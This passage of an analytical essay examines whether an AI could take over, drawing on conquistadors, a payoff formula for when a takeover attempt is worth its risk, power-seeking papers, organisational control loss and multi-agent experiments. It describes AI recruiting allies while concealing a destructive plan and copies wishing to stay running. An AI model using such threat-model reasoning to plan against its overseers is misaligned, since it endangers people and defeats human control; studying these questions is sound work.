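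An AI looking for human allies would likewise need to find people with a quarrel of their own and have something to offer them. Such quarrels are common. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. Recruiting allies this way is a more plausible route around organisational constraints than anything Aum Shinrikyo tried. The sect had to hide its work because almost nobody outside it shared its goals, whereas Cortés could recruit openly because the Tlaxcalans wanted Tenochtitlan to fall. An AI with a destructive goal could recruit as Cortés did only if it hid the destructive part of its plan. Its potential allies would also know what happened to the Tlaxcalans, and could take it as a warning.

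### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked three successful conquerors, which would make conquest look easy. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar cases from the same period, and then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. That is a fair test of whether other successes exist, but it doesn't show how many conquerors failed, because he wasn't searching for failures.

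The same Macmillan textbook lists quite a few unsuccessful expeditions to North America. Juan Ponce de León sailed to Florida in 1521 and died in battle with the Calusa. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a settlement on the Georgia coast in 1526, which sickness and hostile neighbours destroyed. Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition ended in a shipwreck in 1528. Hernando de Soto set out in 1539 with more than 600 men, a larger force than Cortés had started with, and spent three years looking for another Peru without finding one. Francisco Vázquez de Coronado returned to Mexico City empty-handed in 1542, according to The Story of Texas. *The Western Invasion* adds Tristán de Luna y Arellano, whose ships a hurricane sank, and three more failed attempts to settle Florida between 1560 and 1563.

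That makes nine failures in North America and two famous successes further south, a success rate of 18%. Counting two other ventures would lower the rate. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition over the snowbound Andes to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, but a rival had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than thirty years.

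Kokotajlo answers that such expeditions mostly failed to find an empire, not to conquer one. He guesses that six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell, so the Spaniards did extremely well when they attacked large empires.

This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the lesson. An empire has a capital, a ruler to take hostage and officials who already collect tribute, so an invader who captures the ruler and the capital can use the existing administration. The peoples of Florida had no single ruler whose capture would have given Spain the whole region, and they kept fighting. Florida also had no gold, which gave Spain less reason to persist. For AI, this suggests asking how much of the world someone could control by capturing a few central points. A government that runs its ministries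 through one computer system may be vulnerable in the way the Inca empire was.

Two successes are also a small sample, and both were narrow. Cortés nearly lost everything on the night he fled Tenochtitlan, and Kokotajlo accepts that the Spaniards came close to destruction several times. Nobody knows how often the same expedition would have won if it had set out ten times.

### An exchange rate between skill and material

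Unlike a conquest, a chess game can be replayed as often as people like. The stronger player can also give odds, which means starting without some of the pieces. The handicap at which the two players score evenly shows how much material the stronger player's extra skill is worth against that opponent.

Players traditionally count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. A player who starts without a queen has 30, and one who starts without the queen and both rooks has 20. Starting without a given piece is a bigger handicap against a strong opponent than against a beginner, who may soon lose the advantage by mistake.

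In 2023 an amateur played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, with major pieces (queen and rooks) removed from the engine's side. The amateur could win when the handicap was large enough, and concluded that intelligence counts for a lot but doesn't obviously beat greater resources.

The experiment was a good idea, but Stockfish was the wrong engine for it. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, it rates nearly every move as losing, so its ratings barely separate moves that set a human a difficult problem from moves that don't. It may even allow exchanges, which make the opponent's extra queen easier to use.

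Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have since trained versions of their engine to play at odds. These versions avoid exchanges, keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. In fast games, the version that starts without a queen beats most club players, and the one that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters. The engine improved because it was trained for these positions, as the rules and the value of the missing pieces were the same as before.

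So the 2023 experiment underestimated how much material skill can replace. It tested one engine that nobody had prepared for the task, so its result is only a lower limit. The same caution applies to any test in which an AI system fails at something its developers never trained it to do. But no amount of training would let an engine with a king and three pawns beat a competent player with a full set of pieces. Thinking time also matters. The engines' most striking results come from games in which the human has only a few minutes, and people do better when they can think for longer.

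Chess is also less favourable to the weaker side than war in one respect, because a player can't persuade the opponent's pieces to defect. Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, comes closer to what happened in Mexico, because a captured piece joins the side that took it. In such a game a small early advantage can grow, and the number of pieces at the start is a poor guide to the result.

### When an attempt is worth making

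Having some chance of success doesn't make an attempt sensible. Suppose an agent can secure a payoff S by carrying on as it is. If it attempts a takeover, it gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L. All three are on the agent's own scale of value. It should try if

pG − (1 − p)L > S, which is the same as p > (S + L)/(G + L).

With G fixed at 100, the chance of success has to exceed these values:

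| Secure payoff S | Failure costs nothing | Failure costs 50 | Failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 90 | 90% | 93% | 95% |

An agent with little to lose will therefore accept poor odds, while a comfortable one needs to be nearly certain of success. Cortés was closer to the first kind, because his expedition was illegal and he could expect arrest if he gave up and went home. If we set S at −20 and L at 50, he needed only a 20% chance of success.

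Threatening to delete an AI after a failed attempt raises L, assuming the AI cares about deletion. But if it expects its developers to delete or retrain it anyway, S is also low, and the threat adds little deterrence. Giving such an AI something it wants to keep might deter it more.

Katja Grace, whose doubts about AI risk came up earlier, argues the opposite about most goals. She would like some good romance, for example, and doubts that taking over the universe is the best way to get it. Anyone who can get most of what they want by ordinary means has little reason to attempt a takeover, which is dangerous and takes a lot of resources. Such an agent belongs in the bottom row of the table. An AI that wants to prove a theorem probably does too, if its owners are happy to lend it the computers. Takeover is most likely to be worth the risk for goals that ordinary means do very little to achieve,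 such as filling the galaxy with something that people don't want.

The formula assumes the agent knows p, which the conquistadors didn't. De Soto presumably thought he had a good chance of finding another Peru. People who overestimate their chances are more likely to make an attempt, and the same would hold for AI systems. Such attempts would usually fail, but failed attempts can still harm others. De Soto's men slaughtered many people and found nothing. A less ambitious plan could also have better odds, since taking control without killing everyone may require much less.

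### Would an AI want power in the first place?

People often argue that AI is dangerous because power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it. Philosophers call such a goal instrumentally convergent. If the argument works, people can predict this behaviour without knowing an AI's ultimate goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the claim precise. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly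 prefer it and will accept at least some small risk to get it.

Real choices are rarely like that, because most open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

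An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster does better in the first position, which guarantees it a good result, than in the second, which leaves an 8% chance of the disaster. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better in the second position, where its chance of success is 25% rather than 11%. Neither position is simply more powerful, and which one an agent picks depends on what it wants.

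Near-absolute power is an exception, since an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument predicts more about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than about one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power is very risky. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to try if it had a limited chance of success and much to lose if it failed. This is the question in the table above, and answering it would require knowing how S, G and L vary across the goals that AI systems might have.

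In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that even a proof that power is useful would not be enough. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity to gain power, which few people want to do, and not only because they expect to fail.

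Thorstad's objection concerns G in the formula. An agent that puts some value on human freedom has to subtract the harm of a takeover from its benefits. If that leaves G at 5 while S is 10, the agent won't try even with a 100% chance of success.

He also criticises the best-known mathematical result in this area, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They represent being switched off as a state that an agent can never leave. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among states then favour staying on, because staying on leads to more states. Thorstad proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never return to the world. By the same counting, most agents would now choose Dreamland. Either that is an easy way to make AI safe or, as seems much more likely, counting states reveals little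 about what a trained system will do. Thorstad adds that training doesn't shuffle values at random, just as it isn't mere luck that he values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her.

His positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This reassuringly suggests that it understands morality, but an answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how a system would act with real power at stake.

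The two philosophers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he isn't sure that giving them good goals will be hard. But he points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's objections show that the usual arguments haven't established a chance that high, but they don't show that the chance is lower.

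An AI that is short of machines or allies is less likely to succeed at a takeover, so fewer goals would make an attempt worthwhile. But the shortage deters the AI only if it knows about the shortage and can't expect to make up for it by borrowing from others, as Cortés did.

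## The large company compared with an organisation of AI copies

Cortés relied on allied soldiers who had their own reasons to fight, and companies similarly get employees, lenders and suppliers with different aims to contribute to one plan. A large company can do things that no individual can, and it usually seeks more money and influence than it has. Katja Grace thinks this makes companies an awkward case for people who expect advanced AI to take over.

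### Grace's argument from companies

Grace takes the standard argument for AI risk and puts the word "corporation" where "AI" used to be:

1. Companies pursue goals, because pursuing goals pays.
2. Their goals would be disastrous if they pursued them without limit. Maximising revenue, for example, is useful for a while and harmful later.
3. Companies are far more capable than any single person, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control of the future.

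Companies cause harm and seek power, but few people expect them to end civilisation. If the argument fails for companies, it needs a further premise to work for AI.

Grace suggests three ways in which companies might differ from AI. Companies consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and companies may not be clever enough or coherent enough. She asks anyone who relies on such a difference to write it into the argument, so that the argument applies to AI and not to companies. This is a fair demand, and it raises the standard of proof. The argument would have to show that an AI would be cleverer than Google, more united or harder to restrain, rather than only cleverer than a person.

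Governments may be a better comparison, because they are the most powerful organisations people have built. They keep nuclear arsenals, which they would never allow a company to do, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever. It isn't obvious whether their record supports or undermines the argument for AI risk.

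The record of companies is also less reassuring because companies have mostly acted under the restraint of stronger governments, which partly explains their behaviour. The English East India Company had its own army, and it conquered much of India and ruled there until the British government took over in 1858. An organisation of AIs might be subject to the same governments, but that is disputed.

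In Grace's view, human power comes mostly from shared knowledge. Someone twice as clever as everybody else therefore earns more and buys a larger share of the technology available to everyone, but that technology isn't twice as good. Grace says that expecting one slightly superhuman AI to make better weapons than the Manhattan Project did is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Some of society's knowledge is also missing from the internet. A factory, for example, contains the work of the engineers who designed it, and even its owner may be unable to explain how it all works.

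She allows for an exception when a problem is too hard for any one person. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to level nine, humanity as a whole can't solve a level-ten problem either, and the first AI that can is ahead of everyone combined. For most purposes, though, an AI would need to be the size of a society to achieve what a society achieves. It therefore matters how many copies of a system could run at once, and whether many copies could work together better than people do.

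### Why organisations stop growing

Employees and owners want different things, which is one obstacle to a company's growth. A salesman who earns a commission on each contract may sign up customers who will never pay. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, here the owner, depends on an agent who knows more about the job and has interests of his own. (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to the AI agents discussed below.) The owner can hire supervisors, but they are also employees whose interests may differ from the owner's.

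Perfectly loyal staff would not remove the limit. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The rest is control loss. If the fraction is a at every level and the company has n levels, the share that reaches the bottom is

a^(n − 1).

If each manager supervises ten people, an order needs six handovers to reach a million workers. If each handover preserves 90% of the intention, 53% of it reaches the workers, compared with 94% if each handover preserves 99%.

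*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's explanation at length. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The head of a company can also take in only so much. As the company expands, she can't follow the new parts without losing some detail about the rest, so her orders become vaguer. Williamson stressed that both kinds of loss occur even if everyone shares the same goals.

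In his model, the losses eventually make further growth unprofitable. Suppose a worker whose orders arrive intact adds $100 of value an hour, and employing the worker and a share of the managers costs $50 an hour. With ten subordinates per manager and 90% control, profit is highest at six handovers. A seventh would multiply the workforce by ten, but only 48% of the intention would reach the workers, and the company would lose about $2 on every hour of work.

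At 99% control, the most profitable number of handovers is 68, which would require more workers than the Earth has atoms. The company would run out of people to hire or customers to sell to long before that. A modest improvement in control is therefore enough for something other than control to limit the company's size.

Real companies fit this picture only roughly. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of his 2002 thesis, Canbäck reported that no US business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon have since employed well over a million people each, so the limit on employees isn't fixed.

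Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. A manager with a slightly wrong picture of the company asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and ends up with a worse picture. In eight of the ten simulations they display, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions. But they got this result only after assuming that distortion grows disproportionately as the manager's picture deteriorates. With a proportional relationship, their earlier calculations showed ups and downs but no collapse. Because the collapse depends on the single exponent that sets how fast distortion grows, calling it inevitable overstates the result.

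They also dismiss an objection from two other economists, Marris and Mueller, who argued that monitoring could stop errors from building up. They answer that no copy can be more faithful than the original. That is true, but a worker who can look up the original order doesn't have to rely on the copy. Errors compound only when each person hears just the previous person's version.

### What copying is supposed to change

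In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calculates how many workers a developer could get by copying an AI. He assumes that training the first AI with roughly human abilities takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running it takes 10^14 operations a second. The operations used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. This number of copies equals about 6% of the world's working-age population and is more than a thousand times the staff of Google.

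The result is a ratio of two guesses that Karnofsky took from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing such an AI would need. If running the system took ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies, which is still a very large organisation. The calculation answers Grace's point about scale, because it describes hundreds of millions of capable workers rather than one clever individual. But it doesn't cover how they would work together. In a footnote, Karnofsky says he won't go into detail about coordination, and suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other.

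In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job, including management. Hiring and training take years today, but such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, with all of that engineer's skills and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. The restaurant owner whose ten kitchens each cook their own version of her menu could put a copy of herself in every one.

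Patel thinks management would change even more. An AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. A central system would send out specialised copies and absorb what each one learned, perhaps through summaries or by editing its own weights, the numbers that store a model's knowledge. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

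In Williamson's terms, *a*, the fraction of a superior's intentions that each level carries out, would be almost 1, and orders would pass through fewer levels. A handover that takes a human organisation a day might take seconds, so a manager could check the results and correct the order many times in a morning. Greater speed wouldn't make any single handover more accurate, though, and a wrong order would also spread faster.

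Patel is "25% sure" that such firms would work roughly this way. He also thinks a company needs profits and losses to keep its internal plans realistic, and that one that grew too large could lose this check. He expects a principal–agent problem to return in a worse form, because the AI staff would know everything about the business while the shareholders knew almost nothing. The copies' unity would benefit the shareholders only if the copies were working for them.

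When an organisation has a destructive goal, disagreement inside it protects people outside it. Aum Shinrikyo was afraid to recruit experts because any of them might go to the police. A staff of identical copies might contain no informers. Identical copies could also make a crime harder, because if one refused to take part, all of them would, and the organisation could not turn to a more willing employee.

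Copies don't automatically share a goal, however. If each copy wants people to keep that particular copy running, they all want different things. Even copies without that wish may receive different instructions, and a copy told to cut costs can get in the way of one told to improve quality.

### What groups of AI agents do now

Researchers can already run many copies of a model and compare the group with a single one. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 set-ups. It compared a lone agent with four kinds of group: agents working separately, agents debating as equals, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same limit on total thinking.

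| Task | Change in success rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Finding information on the web | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Using a computer's command line | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software | 2% to 15% lower |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

The ranges run from the worst kind of group to the best. Groups did well at financial analysis because agents could study different aspects of a company at the same time. They did badly at crafting because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. When a coordinator split this task among three agents, one researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

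Groups also tended to do worse than a lone agent when the lone agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, so better models have less to gain from this kind of teamwork. Messages added overhead too, which Kim and colleagues measured at 285% with a coordinator and 515% in the mixed groups.

The coordinator made up for some of that by catching mistakes. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, the extra work caused by errors grew by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, so the errors did less harm than these figures suggest.

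The equal budgets make this a good test of organisation, but they exclude the main advantage of copying, which is that Karnofsky's 300 million copies would not have to divide one agent's thinking time among them. A developer with spare computers could accept an overhead of 515% if the group did something that no single agent could. On the crafting task, though, extra agents would probably have hindered the work even with a larger budget.

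In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how performance changes as a group of copies grows. They put between one and eight copies of the same model into a conversation, gave each a personality and an area of expertise, and had the first copy write the final answer after three rounds. Smaller models only got worse as copies were added, while larger ones tended to improve and then decline. On abstract algebra questions, one model scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

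The copies shared a model and the set-up gave them no reason to shirk, so the decline is some support for Williamson's claim that unity of purpose doesn't prevent losses. The decline remained when Li and colleagues padded the conversations to equal length, which suggests that long transcripts weren't the cause. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, and the difference between four copies and eight was four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024, and every copy had to read everything the others had written, which few managers would require of their staff. Li and colleagues cite another team that limited which agents heard from each other. Its groups grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, and the gains levelled off.

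According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of groups of AI agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from poor design, such as sending a task to the wrong agent. Others came from misunderstandings, conflicting objectives or agents not checking their results. They concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent these failures, because even an organisation of very capable individuals can fail if its structure is bad. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which clearer roles and better coordination weren't enough either.

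A manager would recognise most of these problems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also compares AI agents with human teams, and adds that some failures can be more common among the agents. Copies are less useful as checkers because they tend to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, a majority of them will miss about 10%. If they all miss the same errors, the majority will miss 20%, and two of the three reviews add nothing.

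Some organisational constraints may not apply to AI, because a single agent is sometimes a better choice than a group. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces a team of specialists with one agent that has a library of skills. The single agent can perform about as well with much less computing and delay, until the library contains too many skills that are easy to confuse. A human company can't do this, because no employee can learn everyone else's job.

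None of these experiments tests the kind of company Patel describes, because the agents exchanged text and didn't merge what they had learned. The results show only that several copies talking to each other don't yet run a firm well. Real agents have also coordinated on a much larger scale, notably in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### Half a million lines of code

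Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, is a more favourable example of copying. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and decided in 2026 to move it to another language, Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner has an interest in presenting the work well, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works there, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. But Anthropic's own coding tool has run on the Rust version since June.

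The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the code into four parts and assigned 16 copies of Claude to each. They translated all 535,496 lines in about two days, and each batch of changes had to pass two hostile reviews. At the end, none of the code would compile into a working program. Sumner then had Claude fix about 1,600 errors, which took another 12 hours. Some errors were to be expected because he had kept the agents from running slow commands while they translated, but the compiler still found a great many after two rounds of review by copies.

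The task suited a group unusually well, and few jobs divide as easily. Agents could work in parallel by translating different files, as in the financial analysis that Kim and colleagues tested. The old program showed what each part of the new one had to do, so an agent could consult the original instead of another agent's account of it, and Williamson's losses had little chance to build up. If one supervisor could always direct 64 workers, it would take four handovers instead of six to reach a workforce of a million. With 90% control at each handover, 66% of the original intention would reach the workers.

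Writing code is also only part of making software. Somebody has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it, and users have limited interest in new programs. Sumner already had a finished program and wanted it in another language, so he needed no new idea or new customers. With a new product, a shortage of good ideas or willing customers could become the main limit, and more copies of the programmer would then make little difference.

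### When the plan isn't the problem

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, thinks shortages of this kind hold back the whole economy. In his view, growth depends on making physical objects, which takes materials and repeated trial and error. Humanity already has more collective brainpower than ever, so he doesn't think a lack of intelligence is what limits growth. He thinks Silicon Valley overestimates intelligence because it made its money from software, which companies can copy cheaply.

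Fukuyama's best example is about politics. An engineer at a leading AI company suggested in a talk that AI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, and the water authority's workers don't want machines to take their jobs. Shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

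Even if a million copies of the engineer all agreed with one another, the finance minister would still say no. Unity of purpose solves problems inside an organisation, but the obstacles Fukuyama describes are outside it.

Fukuyama goes too far, though, when he writes that a superintelligent machine would have "no way of overcoming them". Many cities have built water systems despite reluctant taxpayers and angry shopkeepers, by compensating the losers or assembling a coalition large enough to outvote them. This takes skill, and there is no obvious reason why an AI couldn't have it. How much better than people it could be at persuasion is a separate question. Fukuyama is also writing about economic growth, so his argument shows at most that needing other people's consent can delay a clever plan for a long time.

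A destructive plan needs less consent than a plan to take control. An AI wouldn't need the finance minister's signature or the residents' money to cut off a city's water. But to control the city afterwards and keep the water running, it would need the engineers to keep coming to work, or machines that could do their jobs.

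## The falling apple: how much can be inferred from little data

To run a city without its engineers, an AI might first have to invent machines to replace them, and inventors normally need many tests. Some people expect a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, to need very few, because it would learn much more from each observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, made an extreme version of this claim in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008).

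In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars start flickering in code at one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which seem to form a picture of another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the time the third arrives, physicists have a decent theory of how things move there, but they have to revise it heavily to fit the new picture.

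Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted most of the evidence he had. He claims that a superintelligence using a webcam to watch an apple fall would seriously consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after three frames. He allows that it might still prefer Newton's older theory.

### What three frames contain

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that the frames contain far too little information. The reply concedes quite a lot. By comparing two frames, a good enough reasoner might work out that the red patch is a solid object turning in three-dimensional space. A third frame would show that its speed is changing.

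At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 11 millimetres further in each interval than in the one before. A webcam whose pixels each cover a millimetre would pick that up. But three positions are only enough to calculate one acceleration, and it takes a fourth to check whether the acceleration is constant. Several explanations fit equally well:

- Everything near the ground accelerates downwards at the same rate.
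- The camera is inside a rocket that is speeding up.
- All masses attract each other, as Newton thought, and there is a planet out of shot.
- Mass bends space and time, as Einstein thought, and there is a planet out of shot.
- The apple is a cartoon.

The last one is a serious possibility. titotal illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

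No webcam could distinguish the first four explanations. In Newton's theory, gravity is slightly stronger closer to the Earth, but over a one-metre fall the difference is about three parts in ten million. Einstein's corrections to Newton are smaller still. Newton's theory also implies that two apples attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and float half a metre apart, the attraction moves each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and any draught would move them much more.

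titotal counts the lack of visible attraction between apples as evidence against Newton. That goes slightly too far, because a theory that predicts an invisibly small attraction isn't contradicted when nobody sees one. Newton's real disadvantage is that his theory needs an enormous planet that isn't in the picture, while the first explanation needs nothing except a rule about falling.

### Listing a theory and having evidence for it

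Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes the problem precise. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A|D)/P(B|D) = P(D|A)/P(D|B) × P(A)/P(B).

The odds of theory A over theory B after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under A than under B. If the frames are equally probable under both theories, the multiplier is 1, and the theory that was more probable beforehand remains more probable.

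Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner starts out favouring simple theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial probability, so a theory that takes 100 bits more than its rival starts about 10^30 times less likely. Only bits that the two theories predict differently can offset this, and in this case the picture's millions of bits include none. Yudkowsky accepts this principle, writing that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit unrelated to a question gives no information about it.

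General relativity may be less complicated than it looks. Its central equation fits on one line for anyone who already knows the geometry, so the theory might not start out much less plausible than Newton's. Einstein didn't wait for a decisive experiment. The online magazine Strange Horizons explains that an odd coincidence in Newton's theory motivated him. The mass that makes an object hard to push is also the mass that gravity acts on, which is why light and heavy objects fall together. Two apples falling side by side show this, and the rocket in the list above resembles one of Einstein's thought experiments.

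However, Einstein also had Newton's theory, a theory of light and centuries of astronomy to work from. The evidence that favoured his theory over Newton's came from telescopes. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, about a hundredth of a degree, and starlight that grazes the sun bends by less than two arcseconds.

So Yudkowsky's literal claim could be true, since a fast enough reasoner might list general relativity among countless other possibilities. But that list would be little help in building a working machine, because most of the theories on it would be wrong. His broader point also holds. People probably do infer much less from their evidence than they could, and a limit on inference needn't be near the human level.

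A real AI would also have far more data than three frames, as titotal accepts. Developers train language models on a large share of what people have written, including Einstein's theory and the evidence for it. An AI would face a similar problem only with questions that the existing evidence leaves open.

### Why nobody can predict a pinball

Chaos limits prediction even for an agent that knows the right theory. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The number of steps that someone can predict is then

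N = log(tolerable error / initial error) / log(growth per step).

Suppose errors in a pinball's position grow tenfold at each bounce. Measuring the position to one part in a million lets you predict about six bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only six more.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast a small error in a ball's path grows on an idealised table with three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. Two balls on almost the same path hit the curved surface at slightly different angles. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and the paths spread apart on the way to the next bumper, so the gap between them grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, by which point the ball may miss the bumper.

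More intelligence doesn't help, because the geometry is already easy. Better instruments help up to a point, and Heninger thinks a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce. It would need to know the ball's starting position to within about 50 nanometres, by his formula. Beyond atomic precision, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because measuring the position more exactly makes the speed less certain.

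This rules out some stories about what an AI could do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. Nobody could plan such a chain, because at some point it would pass through something chaotic.

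Most plans don't depend on such predictions, though. Expert pinball players avoid the bumpers as much as they can. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a companion post to Heninger's, concludes that intelligence is mainly about steering events towards a result rather than predicting them.

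Steering is easier because errors don't have time to build up. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, she would only need to predict one bounce ahead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which swings chaotically but stands upright if a motor vibrates it fast enough. It also points out that people plan successfully in a chaotic world, so chaos alone can't stop an AI from doing so. A sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth using, and nobody has shown that.

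But steering a system requires continual access to it. The pinball player has to see the ball and have a flipper within reach, and anyone steering the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the plan daily. An AI that steers what it can't predict needs sensors and effectors (robots, machines or hired people that carry out its decisions). It relies less on prediction but more on these resources, which may also be scarce.

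### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long thought that chaos limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from past weather.

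Vonich and Hakim had GraphCast make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until each forecast came as close as possible to the weather that had followed. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, but they reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

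Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right nudges required knowing the next month's weather. Part of the correction was the same every day, but adding this average nudge to each starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%.

The experiment could still mean that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists thought, and that better measurements would allow longer forecasts. Vonich and Hakim favoured this reading. But when they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Many of the adjustments apparently made up for GraphCast's own faults.

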